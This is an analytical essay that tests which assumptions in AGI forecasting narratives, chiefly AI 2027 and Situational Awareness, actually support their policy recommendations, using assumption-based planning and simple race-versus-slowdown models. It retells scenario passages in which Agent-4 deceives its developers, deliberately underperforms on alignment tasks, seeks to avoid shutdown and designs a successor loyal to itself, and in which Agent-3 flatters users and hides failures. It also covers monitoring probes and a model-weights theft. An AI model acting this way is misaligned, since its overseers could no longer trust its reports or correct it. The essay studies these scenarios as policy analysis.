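# Illustrative Detail and Load-Bearing Assumptions in AGI Strategy Narratives

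## What the narratives say and what strategy is drawn from them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Several people close to the AI industry have written long accounts of how and when it might arrive, and people now cite them in arguments about what governments should do. The two best known are *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, and *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), a scenario with two alternative endings.

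Both works predict AGI around 2027 and AI far beyond human ability within roughly another year. Both also assume that whoever gets there first could overpower everyone else, and that China stays competitive partly by stealing from American companies. Yet Aschenbrenner concludes that the United States must win the race and calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful", while Kokotajlo's group prefers slowing down and has since proposed a treaty with China. The different advice must therefore come from something other than the plot they share.

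Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. A timeline is the expected date of AGI or a related milestone, usually given as a spread of probabilities over many years. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from automating some or all of AI research to superintelligence. The lead is how many months the front-runner is ahead of its nearest rival. Alignment means getting an AI to reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, and people in the field disagree widely about how much time, effort and luck that will take.

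### Two stories about 2027

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, the group responsible for making AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent. He released his 165-page manuscript on 4 June 2024. Kannegieter (2024) points out in *AI Timelines and National Security*, a critical review, that he was raising money at the time for an investment fund built on the manuscript's thesis. The manuscript is mostly argument, with a story running through the later chapters. Aschenbrenner extrapolates the growth in computing power and the improvement in algorithms to predict AGI by about 2027. He expects AGI to then automate AI research, which would bring superintelligence soon after.

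Aschenbrenner tells the story itself in *The Project*, the chapter of Situational Awareness on government involvement. The mood in Washington turns sombre around 2026 or 2027, the leading laboratories "voluntarily" merge, Congress appropriates trillions for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure location. He compares this to the spring of 2020, when the American government ignored Covid for weeks and then shut down the country. At the end of the series, he concedes that he has almost certainly got important parts of the story wrong, then calls it the "single most likely scenario" for the rest of the decade.

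Kokotajlo and colleagues published their scenario on 3 April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit. Kokotajlo is another former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the text to make it readable. The story runs month by month from mid-2025 and follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain uses its AI systems for AI research, and a progress multiplier measures how many times faster algorithms improve with AI help than with human researchers alone. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and about 50 by September 2027. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal a model called Agent-2. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and is secretly working against the company. Staff find circumstantial evidence of this, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York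 Times*. In October, with DeepCent two months behind, a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and in mid-2030 the AI that has taken charge by then kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 against continuing. OpenBrain's researchers catch Agent-4 lying, shut it down, and build weaker models whose reasoning humans can read. The company loses its lead as a result. The President restores it by having the trailing American companies sell OpenBrain most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's AI computing capacity from 20% to 50%. In February 2028, the President chooses a strategy summed up as "We win, they lose" over a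 deal with China. Superintelligence arrives two months later, and humans stay in control.

### What the authors of *AI 2027* recommend

By its own account, *AI 2027* draws very little strategy from its scenario. Its introduction states, "Our goal is predictive accuracy," and it describes itself as "not a recommendation or exhortation". The scenario was written forward from the present by repeatedly asking what would happen next. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (role-playing games in which participants act as companies and governments) and on comments from more than a hundred people. The race ending was written first because it seemed to the team the most plausible continuation. The slowdown ending was then written to show how things might turn out better from roughly the same premises.

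The year 2027 was the authors' modal estimate (the single most likely year), and their medians (the dates by which they gave even odds) were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander told readers to think of *AI 2027* as "an 80th percentile fast scenario". On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project explains that its tabletop exercise starts in April 2027 because that is the last point in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The committee's vote comes six months after that point, so people are drawing strategy from the part of the scenario its authors trust least.

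Just before its two endings split, AI 2027 has a box headed "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation". There the authors say they "do not endorse many of the choices made in either branch", though they think the "slowdown" choice is better than the "race" choice. Almost the only explicit advice is that a company with an AI like Agent-4 and evidence like the leaked memo should stop and reassess, even with a rival two months behind. The box does not assess the other decisions individually. In the slowdown ending, the American government concentrates the industry in one company, disrupts DeepCent with cyberattacks and turns down a deal, and readers cannot tell from the box which of these the authors would defend. They promised only that their eventual policy proposals would be "quite different".

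Readers have drawn lessons anyway. One online commenter suggested buying Nvidia shares, moving to the United States (since it is decisive in both endings), and publicising the scenario so that powerful people would push for the slowdown path. The last idea is natural, since humanity survives in the slowdown ending and dies in the other. But the same plot could just as easily persuade someone that America needs the largest possible advantage in computing power, because that advantage rescues OpenBrain after it slows down. AI 2027 does not endorse either inference.

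The AI Futures Project published its own plan, *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", in July 2026 and presents it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that the aim is for development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, report that the authors give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of being carried out, and that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it is adopted.

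In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A, says it begins in a timeline similar to that of *AI 2027*, heading for the same badly controlled intelligence explosion. In Plan A, however, the American government makes only good choices, the most important of which is a joint regulatory regime with China. The same team has written one future in which the President opts for "We win, they lose" and another in which the President negotiates, so their similar premises evidently do not determine the strategy on their own.

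### The strategic conclusions at issue

Aschenbrenner is far less reticent. He states most of his advice outright in *The Free World Must Prevail*, the Situational Awareness chapter on China, and adding what Kokotajlo's group favours gives six conclusions to account for:

- The United States should secure its AI laboratories against espionage. This is Aschenbrenner's most urgent demand. Writing in mid-2024, he warned that the laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs behind AGI within 12 to 24 months, or even the model weights, the learned numbers that amount to a copy of the system. The theft of Agent-2 is just the kind of event he had in mind, though Kokotajlo and colleagues attach no explicit advice to it.
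- It should build the largest computing clusters at home, and expand its power supply to do so, rather than put them in "dictatorships that offer easy money". The question hardly comes up in *AI 2027*, where American companies already hold about 70% of the world's AI computing capacity.
- It should preserve its lead over China. Aschenbrenner wants something like two years, on the grounds that a two-month lead leaves "no margin at all for safety".
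- It should expect a government-run AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner says his main claim here is "not normative, but descriptive", but in the same chapter he calls such a project the only sane option available. A reviewer in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* puts it fairly: he "both calls for and expects" a new Manhattan Project.
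- A developer with serious evidence that its AI is misaligned should slow down, even at the cost of its lead. This is the one choice at the branch that Kokotajlo and colleagues endorse.
- The United States and China should agree on a verified slowdown before anyone builds superintelligence. This is the core of Plan A. Aschenbrenner would do things in the opposite order, offering China a deal once it is clear that America will win.

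The fourth item has gained the most ground in official Washington. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how such a project could be made secure, the idea had circulated in Silicon Valley for years and reached the mainstream with Aschenbrenner's manuscript. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. This sequence of events doesn't establish that his story in particular persuaded the commissioners. Still, he labels his claim descriptive, and a similar project is now a formal policy recommendation.

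The "race" and "slow down" positions are closer than those labels suggest, because both camps want extra time at the dangerous moment. Aschenbrenner rejects an indefinite pause, but he thinks it may well be necessary to delay by about six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to get more assurance on safety. He wants a long lead so that part of it can be used for this delay. OpenBrain does much the same in the slowdown ending, with a smaller lead. Aschenbrenner would get the extra time by being far enough ahead of China, while the AI Futures Project, in Plan A, would get it by agreement with China.

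This advice does not depend on the name OpenBrain, on the committee splitting 6–4, or on China putting its datacentre next to the Tianwan nuclear plant. These details are illustrative, because other plausible details would serve just as well. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would change the recommendation. Candidates include the two-month gap and the fact that Agent-4 gets caught. Kannegieter thinks the arrival date is also load-bearing, and argues that even a delay in superintelligence would change what policymakers ought to do.

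The AI Futures Project published *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* in October 2025, six months after its scenario *AI 2027*. The essay otherwise defends writing scenarios, but it lists among the costs that a scenario "does not make clear which details are load-bearing and which are not". It adds that this can draw debate into minutiae, and that footnotes and expandable boxes help.

AI 2027 sometimes explains that a seemingly minor technical detail affects how its story turns out, though most of its details come with no such note. In March 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain's models stop reasoning in written English and switch to "neuralese", long strings of numbers that humans cannot read. An accompanying box acknowledges that the first AIs to automate AI research may still think in mostly honest English. Humans would then have a far better chance of spotting misalignment, and the story, according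 to the box, would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

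## How to tell whether an assumption carries a conclusion

When a story has no box like the one about neuralese, readers have to work out for themselves what would change if a detail were wrong, and a detail's vividness is not a reliable guide to its importance. Military planners had a similar difficulty with their own plans. James Dewar, a mathematician at the American nonprofit research institute RAND, developed a method for dealing with it. In his 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar recalls that he and a colleague, Morlie Levin, started work on the method in 1987 to solve a planning problem for the US Army.

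### Assumption-Based Planning

The Army wanted to think about its doctrine up to 30 years ahead, and its usual approach was to project current trends into a most likely future. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, an earlier report under the same title, argued that this is reasonable in stable periods but that in very uncertain times no single future is likely enough to plan for. (The Soviet empire had collapsed while they were still developing the method.) They proposed starting from the existing plan and asking what it takes for granted. The method has five steps:

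1. List the assumptions behind the plan.
2. Pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable.
3. Define signposts, which are events or thresholds showing that a vulnerable assumption is weakening or has failed.
4. Define shaping actions, which try to control whether the assumption fails.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it fails anyway.

Dewar's opening chapter, *The essence of Assumption-Based Planning*, illustrates the steps with a dinner for two on a restaurant patio. A forecast of evening rain is a signpost. If the car has been unreliable, taking it in for repair is a shaping action, while arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedge. The assumption that the other person is available is load-bearing, because the dinner can't happen without them. That assumption is very vulnerable on a first date but fairly solid for a spouse's birthday.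 A load-bearing assumption may therefore be little cause for worry, and the method concentrates on those that are also vulnerable.

Dewar (2002), in *A taxonomy of assumptions*, defines an assumption as a "judgment or evaluation about some characteristic of the future" that underlies an organisation's plans. The 2002 book calls an assumption load-bearing if the plan's success depends heavily on it. Earlier versions of the method used the word "important", which Dewar and colleagues applied to an assumption whose negation would significantly change the plan. They had to warn readers that this was not the usual meaning of the word. For example, the Army had spent a great deal of money and energy preparing to fight alongside other nations, but its plans would stay the same if it fought alone in some instance, so the assumption that it would have allies was not "important". The assumption that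 its long-range weapons would work was important, because the whole concept suffered if they didn't. The term "load-bearing" avoids this confusion, but the older definition is more useful for stories, because a reader can ask whether a recommendation would change even where there is no plan to succeed or fail.

An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event could make it fail before the furthest date the planners are considering. Without such a date, every assumption is vulnerable. An assumption may also fail in several ways. The U.S. Army had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. That assumption could have failed if Europe had been overrun, if the Europeans had asked the Americans to leave, or if voters at home had forced a withdrawal. Instead, the threat disappeared, which Dewar and colleagues admit nobody would have picked as the most plausible failure.

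Applying the method to a draft of the Army's future doctrine turned up 23 assumptions, 15 stated in the documents and eight left implicit. Of the nine that the report prints as examples, only the implicit ones turned out to be arguably important. One was that the United States would have at least rough parity in long-range weapons. This is a single case, but it is some reason to look beyond the premises defended at length in AGI narratives.

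Some recommendations in the AGI debate fit these categories well. Securing the laboratories is a shaping action because it protects the assumption that the United States stays ahead. Aschenbrenner's two-year lead is partly a hedge against alignment turning out to be hard. Dewar and colleagues warn that a badly handled hedge can undermine a shaping action. For example, someone who meets a wild animal should stand their ground and look fierce, because backing away to get a head start may invite an attack. Similarly, a government that wants a rival to slow down could undermine that goal by visibly preparing to race in case the rival refuses.

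*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), draws on the method to find signposts for eight possible futures, which the researchers tested and revised through 26 interviews. They assumed that AGI is possible and will be transformative, and acknowledged that the scenarios lose value if their assumptions prove false. They wanted to widen the range of futures that policymakers consider. Testing *AI 2027* or *Situational Awareness* is a different task because each presents a future already chosen, and readers want to know which parts of it support the advice.

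### Negating one element and repairing the story

A story, unlike a plan, need not contain decisions, so anyone testing a forecast like *AI 2027* has to begin by writing down the recommendation they think it supports. That recommendation should involve a tradeoff. Dewar and colleagues once tried their method on a ranked list of everything the Army would modernise if its budget were unlimited, and the results were unsatisfactory. The assumptions they found were very general because the list covered almost anything that could happen. "Take AI safety seriously" would be just as hard to test. "Stop using Agent-4 even though DeepCent is two months behind" is testable because the company may lose its lead by doing so.

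The test is to negate one element, repair the story so it stays coherent, and see whether the recommendation changes. Negation comes directly from the 1993 definition of an important assumption. The idea of repairing the story comes from the hedging step, where Dewar and colleagues recommend inventing a "fictitious but plausible world" in which the assumption has failed and working out what the organisation should do there.

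The leak to the *New York Times* is replaceable, because the evidence against Agent-4 could reach the people who decide in another way, such as a worried employee briefing an official in private. OpenBrain would then have the same evidence and the same choice, so the advice to stop and reassess would be unaffected. The evidence itself has no such substitute. If the staff never found any, the advice would still be sound for a company that has some, but nobody at OpenBrain would have occasion to follow it.

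The theft of Agent-2 is harder to classify. If the story is revised so that the theft fails, DeepCent presumably falls further behind, unless the revision also lets its own researchers catch up. With a larger gap, OpenBrain gives up less by stopping, so the case for stopping gets stronger. If DeepCent catches up unaided, that case is about as strong as before. The advice to stop holds in both versions, but the advice to secure the laboratories loses much of its point if China doesn't need to steal anything. An element can be load-bearing for one recommendation and not for another, so it makes little sense to call it load-bearing without naming the recommendation.

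As the theft shows, a single negation usually allows several repairs. A tester should try more than one and record everything each repair changes, because someone attached to a recommendation can nearly always find a repair that saves it. If a tester makes alignment easier, then has China draw level to keep the plot going, and the advice changes, nobody can tell which change was responsible. Outsiders can also help by spotting missing assumptions. Dewar suggests showing them the list with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", which invites them to add any that seem obvious to them.

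The repaired story needs only enough detail to answer the question. Dewar and colleagues imagined a world in which American long-range weapons no longer work. Someone who has to make them work again needs to know exactly which enemy systems defeated them, while someone rewriting Army doctrine mostly needs to know that the weapons have failed. Likewise, an engineer would want to know how Agent-4 deceived its developers, but a minister deciding whether to stop it may only need to know how likely deception is and whether a delay would help.

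### Direction, urgency and confidence

A recommendation can change in direction (which action to take) or urgency (how soon to take it). Some elements affect neither and only change how much a reader believes the story.

If Agent-4 shares its developers' goals and they can confirm this quickly, OpenBrain would lose part of its lead through prolonged delay and gain nothing, so the direction of the conclusion reverses. If the whole story happens in 2035 instead of 2027, with the same two-month gap and the same evidence, the committee should still decide the same way. The date affects urgency, however, because the government would have had eight more years to secure laboratories and train their guards. A real delay would probably change other things too, including the gap, so a realistic change of date may affect more than urgency. The datacentre's location at Tianwan affects only confidence,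 since a reader who knows that there is a nuclear plant there may find the story more convincing.

Elements of this last kind can still influence policy, since an official who finds a story believable is more likely to act on it. But they give no reason to choose one action over another, and they are easy to mistake for evidence when there are many of them.

Urgency depends not just on the arrival date but also on how long an action takes and how much warning there will be. Dewar and colleagues say an action can wait if there will be enough warning to carry it out before the assumption fails, or if the organisation can carry it out quickly once the failure is plain. Otherwise, planners should consider doing it now. Protecting a laboratory against a foreign intelligence service may take years, and a successful theft may give no warning, so this protection can be urgent even on a fairly late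 timeline. Halting the use of a model could take a day, so it may be able to wait. If an action takes five years to prepare and AGI is two years away, the action is no longer an option, so a change of date can affect a strategy's direction as well as its urgency.

### A simple model of racing and slowing

A small model makes it easier to see which assumptions affect the direction of a conclusion. Suppose a developer, or the government behind it, can either race or slow down, and fears that it will lose control to its AI or that a rival will win. Let p be the chance of losing control and q the chance that the rival wins, with R marking the chances under racing and S those under slowing. Let L be how bad it is to lose control, and K how bad it is for the rival to win.

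The expected loss from racing is pR·L + qR·K, and from slowing it is pS·L + qS·K. Slowing is better when its expected loss is smaller, which rearranges to:

(pR − pS)·L > (qS − qR)·K

The left side is the danger from AI that slowing removes. The right side is the danger from the rival that slowing adds.

These numbers are invented for illustration. Let L = 1 and K = 0.5, so a rival's victory is half as bad as losing control. The developer has a 40% chance of losing control if it races and a 20% chance if it slows down (pR = 0.4, pS = 0.2). The rival has a 10% chance of winning if the developer races and a 30% chance if it slows down (qR = 0.1, qS = 0.3). The left side is then 0.20 and the right side 0.10, so the developer should slow down.

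If alignment is easier, the chance of losing control might be 5% under racing and 3% under slowing. Slowing now removes only 0.02 of expected loss and still adds 0.10, so racing is the better choice. Changing the assumed difficulty of alignment has reversed the recommendation, even though the assumptions about the rival are the same.

Only the differences between racing and slowing affect the conclusion. An author could raise the chance of losing control to 70% under racing and 50% under slowing, and the left side would still be 0.20. A horrifying ending is an argument for slowing only if slowing makes that ending less likely. Likewise, a story in which China is formidable whatever America does gives America no reason to race, because the case for racing depends on how much racing reduces China's chance of winning.

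The ratio of K to L also matters. With the original numbers, someone who thinks a rival's victory is exactly as bad as losing control to an AI should be indifferent between the two options, and someone who thinks it is worse should race. This judgment is load-bearing, but it is largely about values. Events might influence this judgment, but they could not refute it the way a rainstorm refutes an assumption about the weather.

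### Why testing one element at a time can mislead

Now give the developer a longer lead, so that slowing raises the rival's chance of winning only from 10% to 12% (qS = 0.12). Even with easier alignment, slowing wins again, by 0.02 to 0.01. Combining the two settings for alignment with the two for the lead gives four cases:

| | Short lead (qS = 0.30) | Long lead (qS = 0.12) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard alignment (pR = 0.40, pS = 0.20) | 0.20 against 0.10: slow down | 0.20 against 0.01: slow down |
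| Easier alignment (pR = 0.05, pS = 0.03) | 0.02 against 0.10: race | 0.02 against 0.01: slow down |

Changing assumptions one at a time can make a recommendation look more robust than it is. Suppose a story assumes that alignment is hard and the developer has a long lead, and it recommends slowing down. The recommendation holds if only alignment becomes easier or only the lead becomes shorter, so neither assumption appears to be load-bearing. But if both change, the developer should race.

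The result also depends on which narrative the tester starts with. In a narrative with hard alignment and a short lead, making alignment easier reverses the advice, while lengthening the lead makes no difference. In a narrative with easier alignment and a short lead, changing either the difficulty of alignment or the length of the lead reverses the advice. Finding that the lead doesn't matter in one narrative therefore shows very little about others.

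It also matters which way an assumption is negated. "The rival is not two months behind" could mean that the rival is two years behind or level. In the starting example, a longer lead does not change the conclusion, but racing would become the better choice if the lead were so short that slowing gave the rival a better than even chance of winning (qS above 0.5). Testing only a longer lead would miss this.

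Dewar and colleagues advised planners to consider each failure of an assumption separately, except where someone can clearly show that a particular combination matters. They accepted that failures could have "important synergistic effects", but thought it impractical to explore all of them in advance. If assumptions can fail in M ways, there are 2^M − 1 combinations of failures, or more than eight million when M is 23.

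That seems a sensible rule for an Army staff that has to write a detailed response to each failure. AGI narratives are easier to test this way because they have few serious candidates. Five assumptions make only ten pairs, and a tester can concentrate on the pairs connected by some mechanism. Alignment difficulty and the lead are an obvious pair, because alignment difficulty determines how much extra time is needed and the lead determines how much is available.

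Planners can also change several assumptions at once. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six critical uncertainties to produce five contrasting futures. A policy may do badly in one of these futures because of a combination of assumptions that testing each one separately would miss. But because the futures differ in several respects, planners still have to change the assumptions separately to find out which of them caused the failure.

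The size of the margin also matters. With easier alignment and a long lead, slowing comes out ahead by 0.02 to 0.01, but nobody knows any of these probabilities to within a factor of two, so errors in the estimates could easily reverse the advice. With hard alignment and a long lead, the advice would stay the same even if the estimates were far off.

### What the model leaves out

The model has no dates, so it can't represent urgency. It offers only two options, although a developer could slow down by a week or by a year. It leaves out negotiation, which might let both sides slow down together without either giving up its position. It also treats losing control and losing to a rival as separate harms that add up, although a rival that wins might then lose control of its own AI.

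The most serious omission is probably the rival's response. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects risk. Getting AGI first is worth A, and getting it second is worth B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance drops to x. Both countries lose c if either accelerates. When its rival keeps to the baseline pace, a country gains by accelerating if (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c. This is close to the inequality above, with the gain from getting ahead on one side and the added danger on the other.

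The difference appears when the other country accelerates. Setting x = 0.3, A − B = 0.5 and c = 0.2 reproduces the 0.10 and 0.20 of the starting example. Against a careful rival, a country that accelerates gains 0.10 and loses 0.20, so it should stay careful. Against an accelerating rival, it still gains 0.10, but both countries already face the loss of 0.20 and accelerating adds nothing to it, so the country should accelerate. In the terms of the simpler model, pR and pS have become equal, because the rival's recklessness endangers everyone whatever the developer does. Changing only the assumption about how the rival behaves reverses the conclusion from slowing down to racing, even though the numbers are the same.

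Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly, with some chance of AGI arriving in each round. If careful development produces better results before AGI arrives, cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, so the timeline affects the direction of the conclusion in this version. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a related series of games to include accumulating risks, which could create conditions for cooperation.

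The 2026 forum essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a game in which each side either builds superintelligence or pauses. If the chance of losing control is below some threshold, each side does better by building, regardless of what the other does. Above the threshold, each side prefers to pause if it is confident that the other will too. The threshold is 10% if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good. It does not depend on how bad losing the race would be, whereas in the inequality above, a large enough loss from losing the race, K, reverses the advice. The two models disagree because the essay's threshold applies to a side deciding whether to break a mutual pause, when it has no active rival to lose to.

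## The argument inside AI 2027

When OpenBrain's committee meets in October 2027, there is no mutual pause for anyone to break, because DeepCent is working as fast as it can. The story in *AI 2027* takes more than two years to reach that vote, but the reasoning behind it fits into six premises:

1. By March 2027, AI can do all the coding involved in AI research, faster and more cheaply than the best human engineers.
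2. AI then takes over the rest of the research, and the progress multiplier climbs from 4 in March to 10 in June and 50 in September.
3. China steals Agent-2 in February, which helps DeepCent cut OpenBrain's lead from about six months to two.
4. Agent-4 is adversarially misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with OpenBrain's and it is knowingly deceiving the company to pursue them.
5. The warning signs are worrying, but each has a possible innocent explanation.
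6. A committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 before anyone can settle what the signs mean.

The decision is hard only if three more premises hold. The first is that OpenBrain can't fall behind for a few months and catch up later. If it could, it should obviously stop. AI 2027 rules this out in half a sentence, which says that a pause could hand China the lead "and with it, control over the future". The second is that the committee can't protect the lead in some other way. The less worried researchers argue that this would take either sabotage, probably by military strikes, or an eleventh-hour treaty, and both seem far-fetched. The third is that continuing is difficult to reverse. Agent-4 is about to design its successor and intends to make the new system loyal to Agent-4, so the committee may not get another chance to stop.

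### Which premises create the dilemma

In AI 2027, the evidence against Agent-4 has to be worrying but inconclusive. Adding random noise to copies of the model makes them better at some alignment tasks, as if they had been deliberately doing those tasks badly. Probes that monitor the model's internal activity keep picking up thoughts about deception and AI takeover, sometimes when Agent-4 has no reason to be thinking about either, but the probes are prone to false alarms. OpenBrain's researchers have also built misaligned models on purpose, and their methods can't reliably detect or fix the misalignment. This shows that Agent-4 could be scheming unnoticed, but not that it is.

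If the evidence were conclusive, there would be little to vote on. In the slowdown ending, proof arrives shortly after the vote, when researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4 saved in different weeks and the copies tell contradictory lies. OpenBrain's leadership then shuts the model down. *AI 2027* says in a footnote that it is "very plausible" that nobody would catch the scheming, and with no evidence there would be no vote. Anyone worried about that case needs advice that applies before the signs appear, such as spending more on ways to find them.

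The fourth premise is easiest to test by comparing Agent-4 with Agent-3. Agent-3 is also misaligned: it flatters its users, covers up its failures, and is honest only about things its training can check. But it isn't plotting against anyone, and OpenBrain uses it for months without a crisis. In the slowdown ending, the company even switches it back on to replace Agent-4. If Agent-4 were no worse than Agent-3, stopping would remove much less danger, and the case for giving up the lead would be far weaker. The dilemma therefore depends on at least a serious chance that the AI is deliberately deceiving its developers.

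Acceleration is probably the most important premise, because it creates both sides of the dilemma. At a multiplier of 50, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, which is why a two-month lead seems so much to lose. Acceleration also prevents people from checking what their AI is doing. In April, humans already need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one. By September, Agent-3 does most of the monitoring of Agent-4, even though it is less capable.

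Suppose instead that experiments were such a bottleneck that the multiplier never rose above 1.5. OpenBrain could then take Agent-4 offline for two months, lose about three months of ordinary progress, and have people do the checking. Agent-4 might be just as treacherous, but stopping would be much easier for the committee.

Automated coding, however, is only one route to that acceleration. An AI might become excellent at choosing experiments while humans still had to repair its code, and if research sped up as much as in the story, the committee would face the same choice. The first premise matters a great deal to whether any of this happens in 2027, but it is background detail for the committee's vote.

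### Best guesses and filler

Eli Lifland is a forecaster and one of the team's three full-time members. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, he says the team tried to give their most likely view on high-level points such as timelines, misalignment and the government's involvement. They then filled in many details that they knew were individually unlikely. They wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, since a vaguer one would have been more likely to come true but less useful.

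Choosing the most likely event each month would have made AI 2027 unrealistically calm. Lifland gives the example of a drastic event with a 3% chance of happening in any month. A writer who always picks the likelier outcome will never include it, but it has about a 60% chance of happening at least once in the 30 months from mid-2025 to the end of 2027. A realistic scenario therefore needs some unlikely events to keep the overall rate of surprises about right, so showing that one of them is improbable is a weak objection. Lifland thinks AI 2027 probably should have included more surprises.

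Agent-4's goals are a good example of filler. The team wrote out several hypotheses about what such an AI would want and put the one they thought most likely into the story. Agent-4 wants, roughly, to keep doing AI research, to gain knowledge and influence, and to avoid being shut down. Lifland recalls giving this outcome "maybe 10% or 20%". But the committee would face the same problem if Agent-4 were instead obsessed with getting high scores in training and willing to deceive OpenBrain to get them, so the relevant probability is that Agent-4 would have any set of goals that led it to deceive and disempower people. That probability could be far higher than 20%.

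It could also be lower than the team thinks, and Lifland's account is less reassuring on this point. The team had quantitative models for computing power, timelines and takeoff, but for how well alignment would go, it had a few whiteboard sessions and a list of possible goals. When the interviewer, Daniel Filan, asks how they decided that the AI would be misaligned, Lifland answers that this was probably the team's median view going in, and that such views are hard to change. He describes himself as "generally confused" about the chance that alignment goes well. Misalignment is the assumption that turns a fast takeoff into a reason to stop, and it is among the least supported in the project, though that doesn't make it wrong.

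The same is true, though it matters less, of the alignment techniques that OpenBrain tries. Lifland considers them important as an "existence proof", a plausible example that people can argue with, but isn't confident that any of them will actually be used.

Lifland also says the team could adjust the computing figures late in the process without changing much else. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029, or making takeoff twice as fast or slow, would have meant a lot of rewriting, so they made few such changes and used the timelines and takeoff forecasts mainly to explain their reasoning.

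The amount of rewriting a change requires is not a reliable test of whether a detail is load-bearing. A change of date can mean rewriting every chapter without altering the committee's best choice. Small changes to the computing figures are harmless only because they are small. OpenBrain regains its lead in the slowdown ending because it has five times DeepCent's computing power, and it would not do so if China had as much.

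### The theft and the gap it leaves

*AI 2027* describes the theft of Agent-2 in a separate technical box. Chinese intelligence uses an insider's credentials to get into servers running the model, extracts the encryption keys, and has about 25 servers leak roughly 4% of the model each, in pieces small enough to avoid an obvious spike in traffic. The active part takes under two hours. A security engineer might learn something from these details, but other readers could substitute a bribed employee or a compromised supplier, because DeepCent would still end up with the same model.

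China doesn't have to steal the model. In the story, spies pass on algorithmic secrets for years, and the last of them sends Beijing the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4 before being caught. With a little more of this spying, DeepCent could plausibly be two months behind in October without ever having had a copy of Agent-2, and the committee's choice would be unchanged. The security advice would change, though, because protecting a file of several terabytes differs from protecting ideas that an employee could often explain in conversation.

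The narrow gap has no such substitute. If DeepCent were a year behind, OpenBrain could spend several months on a safer model and still be ahead, so the team's advice to stop would still hold and be much easier to accept. If DeepCent were level, stopping would put China ahead at once, and the committee would need either stronger evidence against Agent-4 or some agreement with Beijing to justify it. The gap is therefore load-bearing for the dilemma and for the case for racing, while the advice to stop would weaken mainly if the gap were smaller.

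The gap also limits what a good ending can look like. Lifland told AXRP that the team had trouble writing a realistic slowdown ending that would still work if alignment took longer than two or three months. OpenBrain could get more time only under geopolitical assumptions they found very hard to justify. They settled for an ending in which the developers' methods happen to work, though the developers can't be confident that they do.

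Filan suggested, and Lifland agreed, that this ending is mostly a forecast of what governments would do and is somewhat wishful about alignment, while the team's next scenario would be the reverse. That scenario became Plan A, in which the team replaced the premise that there is no deal and so arrived at a different strategy.

### One company and one vote

American rivals hardly figure in the October decision. AI 2027 puts them three to nine months behind OpenBrain, and in July 2027 they are only just approaching what OpenBrain had in January. Once DeepCent is two months behind, OpenBrain's closest competitor is Chinese. The company's lead is then roughly the same as the country's, and a single committee can decide what to do with both.

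AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) removes this simplification by giving OpenBrain two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only one month behind going into 2027. Lifland attributes this variant to Steven Veld, a research fellow working with the team.

If the scenario included NeuroMorph and Elaris at the time of the October meeting, with DeepCent still two months behind, the committee could not bring about a slowdown by itself. If OpenBrain stopped, one of the other two would take the lead a month later, perhaps with an AI that is just as misaligned. However, the United States would lose less than in the original scenario if OpenBrain stopped alone, because it would still have a company ahead of DeepCent. The advice to stop may well still hold, but it would have to go to a government that can stop all three companies or inspect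 their models.

Lifland adds in the AXRP interview that close competitors would probably release their models sooner, so the public would have a better idea of what the companies had. He says the companies might also distrust each other and race harder. Power would be less concentrated, unless the government used only one company's AI, in which case that company could probably crush the others.

AI 2027 assumes a single leading company, which determines who can act on its advice. Lifland recalls that when the team started writing in early 2024, OpenAI was probably ahead, and the default was to predict that this would continue. By the time they were close to publishing, the race had tightened and several leaders seemed more likely. They kept the single leader partly because changing it would have meant reworking the whole scenario.

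### What happens after the vote

Everything in the race ending happens after the committee has chosen. It can bear on the choice only by affecting how bad the consequences of continuing are, how likely they are, or how soon they become irreversible. Most of the best-known scenes could be replaced without changing any of these.

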